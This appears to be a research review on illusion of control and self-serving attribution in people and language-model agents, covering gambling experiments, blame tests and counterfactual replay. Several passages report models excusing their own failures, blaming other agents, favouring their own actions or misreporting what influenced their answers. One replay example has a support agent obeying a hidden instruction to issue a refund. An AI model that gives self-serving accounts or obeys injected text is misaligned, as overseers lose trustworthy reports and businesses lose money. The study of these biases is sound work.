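In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. Before the draw, the seller asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. Workers who had picked their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, the tickets showed either familiar letters or unfamiliar symbols, and Langer offered to swap them for tickets in a lottery with better odds. People holding familiar letters refused more often. In a card game of pure chance, people bet about 16 cents a round against a nervous opponent and 11 cents against a confident one.

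Langer concluded that people become too confident when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for instance because it involves choice, familiarity or competition. But people may ask a higher price for a lottery ticket they picked because they like it more, not because they think it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. When it did, it was because some participants already believed the identical options were different.

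In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965), participants pressed one of two buttons on each of 60 trials and either scored or didn't. The experimenters set the chance of scoring for each button, so the difference between the two chances measured how much the choice mattered. Afterwards, they asked participants directly to rate their control from 0 to 100. The ratings rose with the number of times participants had scored and were almost unrelated to the difference between the buttons.

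*Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (Alloy and Abramson, 1979) tested how accurately students judged their control over a green light. On each of 40 trials, students either pressed a button or didn't, and the light then came on or stayed off. When pressing made no difference, students without depression overestimated their control if the light came on often (75% of the time, but not 25%) or if it won them money. They also underestimated real control when the outcome was unwelcome. Depressed students were more accurate. This finding became famous, but *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested 380 people and found no link between depressive symptoms and illusory control.

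The effect of frequent success is better supported. The review *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes both this effect and people's tendency to overestimate the influence of a cause that is present most of the time. Both conditions hold for an agent that restarts nearly every failed service and sees most of them recover.

In all tests where participants have no control, any error must be an overestimate, because ratings can't go below 0. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control participants had. People with little control overestimated it, and people with a lot of control underestimated it. Imprecise judgment alone can produce this pattern. If uncertainty pulls every answer halfway towards the middle of a 0–100 scale, someone with no control answers 25 and someone with complete control answers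 75. Researchers who tested only the person with no control would report an illusion of control.

### Judging a drug that does nothing

The contingency between an action and an outcome is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without the action. The simplest way to calculate it is from a table of counts:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the pill** | 40 | 60 |
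| **Did not take the pill** | 40 | 60 |

Here the contingency is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. The top row alone shows only that 40 people took a pill and got better. The bottom row shows that just as many recovered without it. The contingency equals the pill's influence, compared with taking nothing, only if the two groups are otherwise alike.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three language models 1,000 medical scenarios with zero contingency. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and stated who took a treatment and who recovered. In most of them, the prompt told the model to imagine that it was a doctor. The model then had to rate the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective") and reply with the number alone. Each model rated every scenario ten times:

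| Model | Median rating | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

All three models are now at least two generations old. Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as a sign of the illusion, and their statistical test shows that the ratings are not centred on 0. This is a weak test for the reason Gino and colleagues identified. A model that picked numbers at random would average 50 and count as having a strong illusion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers, and suggest that Gemini's zeros may reflect variability rather than a better grasp of the problem.

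Noise can't explain all the results, though. Random ratings between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, but GPT-4o mini's ratings cluster around 76. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, whose medians are at or near the middle of the scale, where we might expect an uncertain model to answer.

Some rating above 0 may also be reasonable. If 100 patients are split evenly between treatment and no treatment, and 40% of each group recover, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. The data would be compatible with a modest benefit, but not with a rating of 76. Prior knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the high ratings either, since the models rated invented treatments such as "Glimber" no lower than real ones.

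Alternatively, the models may have made the same mistake as Jenkins and Ward's participants and reported how often treated patients recovered. For the table above, that would give a rating of 40. Carro and colleagues propose adding scenarios in which the treatment helps or harms, which would show whether ratings follow the contingency or the recovery rate.

The form of the question also seems to matter. In an earlier paper also titled *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. Writing as journalists, the models presented the correlation as causal in 17.5% to 35.4% of headlines. An earlier study of press releases written by people found a rate of 22%. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the models' results seemed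 much closer to people's when they wrote text than when they chose a number.

Neither paper tests how a model judges its own actions. Carro and colleagues distinguish active contingency experiments, in which participants decide on each trial whether the possible cause is present, from passive ones, in which they only observe. Alloy and Abramson's students had the active role because they chose whether to press the button. The models had the passive role and judged the effect of a drug that someone else had given.

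### Newer models and illusory patterns

Models released since then still infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with about 100 people on each of three tasks. The tasks come from a 2008 experiment by Whitson and Galinsky, who found that people see more illusory patterns when they feel they lack control. Mai and colleagues used the tasks without varying control.

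In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour (18 to 8 and 9 to 4). They then chose a teammate from either community. People chose from the smaller community 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%.

A preference for the larger group can be rational, although it looks like a bias towards the group with more good deeds in total. Suppose a reader starts out considering every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 100% equally likely. After reading, the best estimate is 67.9% for the larger group and 66.7% for the smaller one, because more evidence justifies a larger move away from 50%. Mai and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the larger group behaves slightly worse (16 to 8, compared with 9 to 4). GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time. Under the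 same assumption, preferring the larger group here is a mistake, but the estimates differ by only about one percentage point, and someone who started out more sceptical would still make the same choice.

In a second task about companies, GPT-5 chose the company with fewer reports 9% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for people.

The third task is more convincing because the neutral answer is in the middle of the scale, so random errors would not push the average up. Participants read two stories in which events might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for people, 5.54 for GPT-5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence, as its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection and rose to 6.98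 when there was direct evidence for one. But it rated ambiguous stories almost as high as those with direct evidence. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect, although their average rating was still 11% higher than people's.

These results make it plausible that a newer agent would also overestimate its role in a success that followed its own action. They don't show that it would, because the tasks concern other people, companies and events.

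### A model's forecast of its own success

An earlier benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases per bias. In the item on the illusion of control, an organisation has just hired the model to supervise a business activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time. The model estimates its own chance of success in steps of 10 percentage points, and any answer above 50% counts as a sign of the illusion.

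Some versions add one of Langer's cues: competition against others, full freedom of choice, familiarity with the activity or deep involvement in carrying it out. GPT-4o's average score was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the benchmark's most common formula, answering 60% when the correct answer is 50% would score 0.17, so the effect was small.

The base rate of 50% is in the middle of the scale, which avoids one-sided errors. But the item replaces Langer's lottery with a business activity, where skill matters. A manager who knows the work well may have a better chance than average, so an answer of 60% isn't necessarily wrong. The item also measures expected success rather than perceived influence. A model could expect to succeed 60% of the time because it thinks the market is improving, without believing its own decisions make any difference.

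### Slot machines

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a slot machine that they play repeatedly, seeing the results as they go. The version for the NeurIPS 2026 conference covers six models. Each model starts with $100 and decides in every round whether to bet or stop. Bets win 30% of the time, and a winning bet pays three times the stake, so the average return is 90 cents per dollar bet.

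In half the games the stake was fixed at $10. In the other half the model could choose any stake from $5 upwards. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by adding up to five modules, which told the model to set its own target, told it to maximise its reward, hinted at hidden patterns, or stated the payout or the win rate. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule:

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing its bets | Average bet when choosing |
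|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

Choosing how much to bet didn't help the models win. Depending on the model, they lost 9% to 15% of the money they bet, roughly the loss expected from a 10% disadvantage.

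Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the size of the bets. A player who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten times to lose $100, and with fixed bets the models played only 2 to 9 rounds on average. A player who bets everything on the first spin goes bankrupt 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore ran further games in which the fixed bet equalled the maximum allowed when the model chose its own bets. When that amount was $70, Gemini went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% of games in which it chose, even though its average bet was lower when it chose ($47.90 compared with $64.50).

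They then separated the freedoms involved, using Llama:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after the first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model names its stake once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model can revise its stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model can revise its stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

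Letting Llama choose its stake once made little difference. When it could change the stake every round, its bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85%, even though its average bet fell. The model kept playing after losses until it ran out of money.

This resembles Langer's finding that choice makes people more confident, but the options also differ in risk. After losing a fixed $70 bet, a player has $30 left and, under the rules, must bet all of it to continue. A player who can change the stake can bet $5 instead. Each further bet then carries less risk, so a model may continue without believing that it can influence the machine.

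### False beliefs about control, or something else

An illusion of control in this game would be a belief that one's choices change the chance of winning a spin. One could test for it by asking the model, before a spin, to estimate its chance of winning, once with a stake it chose and once with a stake drawn at random. The correct answer is 30% in both cases. Bankruptcy rates are not a substitute for this test, because a model can estimate the odds correctly and still bet too much.

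The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence, and some of it shows the illusion of control. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that smaller bets might help, citing its two wins on $5 bets and two losses on $10 bets.

To find out how common such language is, Lee and colleagues searched the responses for fixed expressions. Their first list contains 23 expressions in four categories: belief in patterns, attempts to win back losses, misjudged probabilities and raised targets. The illusion of control is not among these, but it is one of four categories in a second list of 30 expressions, which is based on concepts from gambling questionnaires. This category covers phrases such as "my strategy", claims to be able to beat or time the machine, and mentions of skill. The other three are the gambler's fallacy (believing that a win is due after losses), crediting wins to skill and losses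 to luck, and feeling unable to stop.

Language from the second list appeared more often when the prompt told the model to set its own target. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Llama to 45 for GPT-4.1 mini. It was still 3 to 42 points after Lee and colleagues removed expressions that the prompt might have suggested. They report that the illusion of control and the feeling of being unable to stop account for most of the increase, but they give only combined figures, so the frequency of illusion-of-control language is unknown.

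The search also can't distinguish a false belief from a harmless phrase. It counts "My strategy is to stop after one loss" as illusion of control because the sentence contains "my strategy", although it describes a sensible plan. Lee and colleagues note that no human readers checked the rules.

Language about winning back losses accompanied risky play most consistently. It became more common in five of the six models when they could choose their bets, and in all six when they set a target. Language about patterns accompanied risky play less consistently, and became rarer in Gemini and Llama when they chose their bets. Wanting to recover lost money is a motive for betting that doesn't require any belief about influencing the machine.

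Targets can have a similar effect. In a second game, models chose between three risky investments and a safe option that returned their money and ended the game. Telling them to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate by 17 percentage points across the six models. The four commercial models also raised their targets during play in about a third of these games, but almost never did so without the instruction. A model that keeps raising its target has a reason to keep playing even if it understands the odds well.

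Ignorance of the odds explains at most some of the models' bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues found that, among prompts with the same number of modules, those stating both the payout and the win rate had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. But even when prompts contained all five modules, including both of these facts, the models went bankrupt in 59% of games where they chose their bets.

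Lee and colleagues saw a larger effect when their instructions spelled out the conclusion, that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the best expected result. In games where the models chose their own stakes, up to $70, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to 0% for Gemma. This suggests that the two models had mostly failed to work out, or to apply, what the odds implied. Models that believed they could beat the machine might have kept playing even after being told its average return.

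Llama's rate fell from 82% to 47%. Its remaining bets could equally reflect a belief that it can beat the odds or a failure to act on information it has. Schmied and colleagues found the second problem in models that reasoned correctly about a bandit problem and then chose a different option.

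## Tests of credit and blame after success and failure

People tend to explain their successes by their own ability or effort and their failures by bad luck or a difficult task, which psychologists call self-serving attribution. The restart agent would show it if it took credit whenever a service recovered but blamed the network whenever one stayed down. Self-serving attribution concerns the difference between what someone claims after a success and after a failure, which distinguishes it from the illusion of control.

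Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, argued that people can take more credit for success than blame for failure even without vanity. People expect their actions to succeed, and they see a closer link between their actions and the results when the results are improving than when they keep failing. They also misunderstand contingency, as Jenkins and Ward's participants did when they judged their control by how often they scored.

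A calculation shows how far the first reason can go. Suppose an agent deals with two equally common kinds of incident. In one, the service recovers only if the agent picks the right fix. In the other, it recovers half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent expects to pick the right fix 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(skill | recovery) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

P(skill | no recovery) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%

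where "skill" means that the incident was of the first kind. The agent puts most successes down to skill and most failures down to chance, with no wish to look good. If it really does pick the right fix 90% of the time, both answers are correct. If it is right only half the time, the correct answer is 50% in both cases. A gap between the two explanations is therefore evidence of bias only if we know how good the agent is.

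Overconfidence can also arise without vanity. Van den Steen (2002) showed that rational agents who start with different beliefs will credit their own successes to skill, and their failures to bad luck, more than an outsider would. Agents choose the actions that look best to them, and they tend to overrate those actions. Suppose three fixes each work 60% of the time, but an agent estimates their success rates at 50%, 60% and 70%. It picks the third and overestimates how often it will work. For the same reason, two partners' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

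*Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level* (2022) models a player who is more likely to take credit for wins, and less likely to take the blame for losses, the more skilled they believe they are. How the player explains each result then affects how much it changes that belief. If losses blamed on luck change it very little, the player can keep overestimating their skill through many losses.

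### A game with hidden luck

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, tested people in a game where they had to work out whether their results depended on skill or chance. Participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen, and then saw whether they had scored. In some periods, they scored if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, while in others the feedback was random. The periods lasted 28 trials on average and changed without warning. After each trial, participants said which kind of period they thought they were in and how confident they were.

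The experimenters adjusted the scoring zone to each person's aim so that everyone would score about half the time in both kinds of period. People actually scored 56% of the time in skill periods and 50% in random ones. If both kinds were equally common, someone who saw only the feedback should have put the probability of a skill period at about 53% after scoring and 47% after failing to score. Whether the feedback matched the hit was a more useful clue, since a point for a poor hit suggests chance.

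The 66 participants identified the period correctly 65% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then excluded 15 people who had answered at chance level or never varied their confidence. The remaining 51 chose "skill" much more often after scoring than after missing, so they were better at recognising skill when they succeeded and chance when they failed.

To find out why, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers. The model included the size of the zone in which the person seemed to expect a point, which was almost twice the true size on average. Participants therefore expected to score with hits that were too far from the centre, and mistook the resulting misses for bad luck. They also gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback, but fixing the zone at its true size worsened the model's fit the most.

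This supports Miller and Ross's point that people expect to succeed. It isn't clear evidence of vanity, because the edge of the zone was invisible, and someone who judged their aim correctly but assumed the zone was large would give the same answers.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were wrong to blame luck for a miss. After a miss, they were more confident during random periods than during skill periods. Their confidence was least useful for telling their right answers from their wrong ones after a miss in a skill period, when blaming luck was a mistake.

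### Telling a model that it succeeded or failed

The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which asked models to forecast their own success, also tests self-serving attribution. The prompt describes a task and states that the model succeeded or failed at it. The model then rates on a 7-point scale how far internal factors explain its performance. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on the benchmark's scale from −1 to 1, which is about what a model would score if it answered 7 after success and 3 after failure.

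This was a large effect compared with GPT-4o's score of 0.15 for the illusion of control. But the result dates from 2024, and GPT-4o was probably not typical even then. The benchmark appears to list biases in order of their average score across 20 models, and self-serving attribution comes below a bias that averages 0.24, so its own average is probably no higher than that.

The item also has no correct answer. The model never did the task, so it has no record from which to work out why it succeeded or failed. A model that assumes it is usually competent has good reason to suspect an outside cause when told that it failed, as in the calculation above.

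### The same failure seen by actor and observer

One way to avoid this problem is to keep the failure the same and change only the model's role. In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by their character. For example, a driver who arrives late blames the traffic, while the person waiting blames the driver.

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 written records of failures. Half involved an agent and a human user, and half involved one agent that planned the work and another that carried it out. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of each failure debatable. In one record, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deletes unused functions. The request is vague, but the agent could have asked what it meant.

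Each model judged every record twice. One prompt told it that it had carried out the work itself, and the other that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one. The table shows how many judgments out of 100 changed with the role:

| Model | With a user: excuses itself, blames another agent | With a user: the reverse | With another agent: excuses itself, blames another agent | With another agent: the reverse |
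|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

A model that sometimes changes its answer at random would do so equally often in both directions, so subtracting the reverse cases in the second column from the first gives a better measure of the effect. For GPT-5 in failures between agents, the difference is 13 points rather than 23. For GPT-5.1 in failures with a user, it is only 4 points, which could easily be chance. But all twelve differences are in the same direction, and most are too large to be noise. The result also fits with *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), in which models rated their own actions more favourably.

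However, GPT-5.1 did not usually excuse itself. In failures with a user, it blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 cases, but when the other party was also an agent, it did so in only 42. Training may have made the model reluctant to blame users. But the instructions for writing these records specified a normal request from the user and a confident but flawed response from the agent, so blaming the agent may often have been fair.

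Li and colleagues also propose ReTAS, a method that trains a model to first give the explanation its role suggests, then argue against it by checking the evidence, and finally settle on a cause. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate examples of this reasoning written by GPT-5.1, then used GRPO to reward it for following the format, naming the correct cause and answering the original question correctly.

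Testing whether an agent assigns blame correctly requires failures with a known cause. Li and colleagues used questions about financial reports and databases, where one program retrieves the evidence and a model then answers. A failure is labeled external if the retrieved evidence lacks something essential, and internal if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is still wrong. Correct answers get a third label.

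Training raised the share of correct labels on the financial questions from 51% to 71%. Qwen3-4B excused itself and blamed another agent in 22.7% of cases before training and 5.4% afterwards. The 22.7% figure overstates the model's natural bias, because the prompts had told it to act as a defensive executor or a critical reviewer. The more convincing result is that the rate fell from 29% to 11% on ambiguous failures between agents, which ReTAS had not trained on.

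On the database questions, the share of correct labels rose from 33% to 61%. But 65% of the test cases contain no failure, so if the score counts every case equally, a model that always answered "correct" would have scored 65%.

### Sharing credit with a partner

In these tests, models judged events they had only read about. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead had agents judge outcomes they had helped to produce. They gave 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, a game that 764 people had already played. Players choose one of nine locations in which to forage. Locations further out offer more food but a higher risk that a predator will catch the player. After practising alone, players form pairs. Each partner chooses a location, and the pair goes to the midpoint.

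After each round, players divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for a capture between themselves and their partner, on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own). On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, and the agents claimed 0.031 more.

The agents' bias was smaller than people's in absolute terms, but agents also varied less from one another. Divided by its spread across individuals, the gap was almost the same for people (0.48) and agents (0.43). The agents chose the middle of the scale in 74% of rounds and never chose the top level. A typical agent used about two of the five levels, compared with four for a typical person.

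An answer in the middle can be correct in this game. The pair goes to the midpoint, so moving either player's choice by one step moves the pair by half a step. In this sense, each player always has half the influence. When two agents chose the same location, they gave themselves exactly 0.50 of both credit and blame.

When the choices differ, a player's effect on the risk of capture depends on which alternative action we compare their choice with. Suppose the bolder player picks location 7 and the more cautious player picks 3, so they go to 5. Compared with copying the other player, the bolder player's choice raised the risk, because copying would have taken them both to 3, where capture is less likely. The more cautious player's choice lowered it, because copying would have taken them both to 7, where capture is more likely.

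The bias also came from different players in the two groups. Among people, the cautious players claimed 0.47 of the credit but accepted only 0.30 of the blame. Among agents, the bolder partners showed the bias, taking 0.66 of the credit and 0.57 of the blame, while the cautious agents took about 0.43 of each.

Players also couldn't attribute a result to luck on this scale. A pair could get caught even after picking a safe location, but the two players still had to divide all the blame between them. The experiment therefore shows how agents share responsibility with a partner, not whether they mistake luck for skill. It also covers only one model, which had instructions to act as if it liked or disliked risk.

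### Credit for doing a lot

Agents can also misjudge contributions for reasons unrelated to who made them. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 stories about two contestants who try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, which is the most force they can produce, and an effort, which is the share of that strength they use. The box moves if their combined force is at least its weight. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much credit or blame each contestant deserved.

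Suppose the box weighs 9. Contestant A has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, while contestant B has a strength of 4 and uses all of it. Each produces a force of 4, so the box stays on the ground. Someone who judges by force blames them equally. But A could have lifted the box by raising their effort to 50%, while B could do nothing more. Someone who judges by whether a different effort would have changed the outcome therefore blames A.

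When two contestants had produced the same force, all three models gave them similar ratings. People gave more blame to the stronger contestant who had held back, and more credit to the weaker one who had tried harder. Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven formulas. The formula that best matched people's ratings averaged a contestant's actual effort with the probability that a different effort by either contestant would have changed the result. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The formula based on force alone matched the models' ratings best overall. Similarly, in a second experiment on how large a bonus each contestant should get, the models rewarded force, while people rewarded effort.

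*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extended the first experiment to ten models, and force best explained the judgments of seven. The evidence for force comes mainly from failures. GPT-4's blame ratings correlated at 0.71 with force but only 0.10 with the formula based on what different effort would have changed. For its credit ratings, the two correlations were 0.82 and 0.80, so the successes barely distinguish between the two explanations. All ten models are now several generations old.

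Rewarding effort is a different error from self-flattery. Suppose one agent runs 40 diagnostic commands on a failed service, and a second agent fixes it by undoing a faulty update. A judge that rewards effort gives most of the credit to the first agent, so if the judge is the second agent, it gives itself too little. A self-flattering judge favours itself whichever agent it is. Removing the agents' names from the record would prevent self-flattery but not the bias towards effort.

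People's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because trying hard may earn someone praise even if it made no difference to the result. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews theories in which people judge what caused an outcome, then consider control, intentions and excuses before assigning responsibility or blame. An agent's answer to "how much credit do you deserve?" may therefore differ from its estimate of how much its action changed the chance of success.

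A separate line of work studies social bias in how models explain other people's successes. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines whether these explanations differ depending on the person's gender, nationality, race or religion.

### What a modest answer can mean

An agent that gives itself half the credit may have judged its influence correctly, may have learned in training that modest answers please people, or may simply pick the middle of any scale. Okada and colleagues' results fit all three explanations, because half was so often a defensible answer.

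A small change to their game would help to tell these apart. Instead of sending the pair to the midpoint, the experimenter could let one player's choice count for 25% or 75% of the final location, and tell the players so. Each agent would then rate its own share of the credit and, in other rounds, the share of a player in another pair. After a success, one would expect roughly these answers:

| Question | Good calibration | Trained politeness | Failure to use the scale |
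|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, when own choice counts for 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Own share, when own choice counts for 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another player's share, when that player's choice counts for 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent might also divide credit equally between any two players out of politeness, which would look like the last column. To detect this, the experimenter could ask the agent how far the pair would have moved if it had chosen one step further out. An agent that answers correctly but still gives itself half the credit understands its influence and is following a social rule.

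A test for confusion between skill and luck needs a rating scale that includes luck and some rounds with openly random outcomes. According to *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), a rational judge attributes the results of such rounds to chance and gives the same ratings of skill and luck after a win as after a loss. If an agent's skill ratings rise after random wins, its expectations of success can't justify the increase, because skill plays no part in an openly random outcome.

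A related question is whether models can tell which outside information affected their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests this by comparing models' reports with the information's measured influence. When tool outputs, metadata or claims of expertise had made no difference to its answers, Qwen3-8B still credited them about half the time. No frontier model in the study was accurate for every type of information.

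## Measuring what an action changed by replaying the run

To find out whether an agent is right about its own influence, researchers have to measure what its action changed without relying on the agent's account.

Models are often wrong even about their own behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change input data so that their own prediction would flip. The models often mispredicted how they would respond to the changed data, and telling them to imagine seeing it first made little difference. Judging from a transcript afterwards is also unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best methods name the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark in which a judge must find the step that made a team of agents fail.

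Replay measures the difference directly:

1. Restore the run to the moment before the action, including the files, the state of any servers and the agent's history.
2. Repeat the original action and let the agent continue to the end. Do this many times.
3. Restore the same moment, take the comparison action instead, and continue as many times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Replay starts both sides of the comparison from the same incident, whereas a randomised trial compares different incidents. Hidden features of the incident, such as how severe the failure is, are therefore the same on both sides of a replay.

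### Why the original action must run again

Suppose the restart agent restarts a service and the service stays down. A researcher restores the run to just before the restart, then replays it 100 times with the restart and 100 times without it. The service recovers in 90 of the replays with the restart and 80 of those without it, so the restart was the better choice and the original failure was bad luck. Comparing the 80% recovery rate with only the original failure would have wrongly suggested that the restart caused the failure.

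This mistake is easy to make because people mostly replay runs that failed. If bad luck contributed to a failure, the run will tend to go better the second time, whatever the researcher changes.

A comparison needs many repetitions to detect a small effect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, calculate that with 50 continuations on each side and success rates near 50%, a comparison reliably detects only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 392 on each side.

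A rerun changes more than the action being tested, because the model also makes new random choices. Some researchers therefore use methods that keep the imagined output close to the actual one. Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that this closeness is useful for some purposes but isn't part of what a counterfactual means. If the model's choices are truly random, its actual answer to one prompt carries no information about how it would have answered another, so running the model on the other prompt is enough. We also want fresh random choices when measuring influence, though they don't settle whether one particular recovery needed the restart.

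### Finding the step that settled the outcome

The program *Causal Agent Replay* applies this idea to every step of a failed run. It treats the run as a causal model and can resample an action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap in another model. Each change has many possible continuations, so the program reports a failure rate with a confidence interval rather than a single outcome.

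One of its examples is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it gives in to such a message 60% of the time and always carries out its decision. Drawing each step again would give these results:

| First step drawn again | Failure rate | Apparent effect, compared with the observed failure |
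|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup had no influence, but it seems to matter as much as the decision to refund because the agent also makes every later choice again, including that decision. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which it calls the point of commitment. In this run, that step is the decision to refund.

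This rule finds the last step at which the failure could have been prevented, which may not be where the agent went wrong. If the agent rechecked the rules before paying and cancelled 20% of wrongful refunds, resampling the payment step would sometimes prevent the failure. With enough reruns, the program would then attribute the failure to the payment step, but with only a few it would still attribute it to the decision, because the interval for the payment step would include zero.

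Subtracting the failure rate before a step from the rate after it shows how much that step changed the rate. In the table, the rate is 60% before the decision and 100% after it, so the decision added 40 percentage points, and the lookup added none. If a tool's result was partly random, this difference includes luck. Repeatedly forcing the original action and letting the environment respond again each time averages out that luck.

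Some failures need two mistakes. *Causal Agent Replay* includes an artificial test in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Its formula implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when drawn again. The failure rates are then:

- 100% if both original mistakes stay in place
- 30% if one stays and the program draws the other again
- 9% if it draws both again

Each mistake raises the failure rate by 70 points if the other stays in place, but by only 21 points if the other is drawn again. The larger figures add up to 140 points and the smaller ones to 42, but the two mistakes together account for 91 points. The Shapley value averages the two cases, which gives each mistake (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points. The program's estimates were 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

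Only these artificial tests have known answers. The program's demonstrations use simulated tools that behave the same way every time, and the program doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

### When one lucky replacement counts as proof

A simpler rule is to try several replacements for a step and call the step responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, with three replacements per step in its main experiments. The paper reports that the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and medical research.

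The problem is that a harmless step can pass this test by luck. If a run that restarts from that step succeeds with probability p whatever the replacement, the chance that at least one of K replacements succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Chance that a rerun succeeds anyway | Harmless step blamed, 3 tries | Harmless step blamed, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% |

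Trying more replacements makes the error more likely. Rerunning the unchanged step the same number of times and comparing the success rates would fix this, but Bonagiri and colleagues don't describe doing so.

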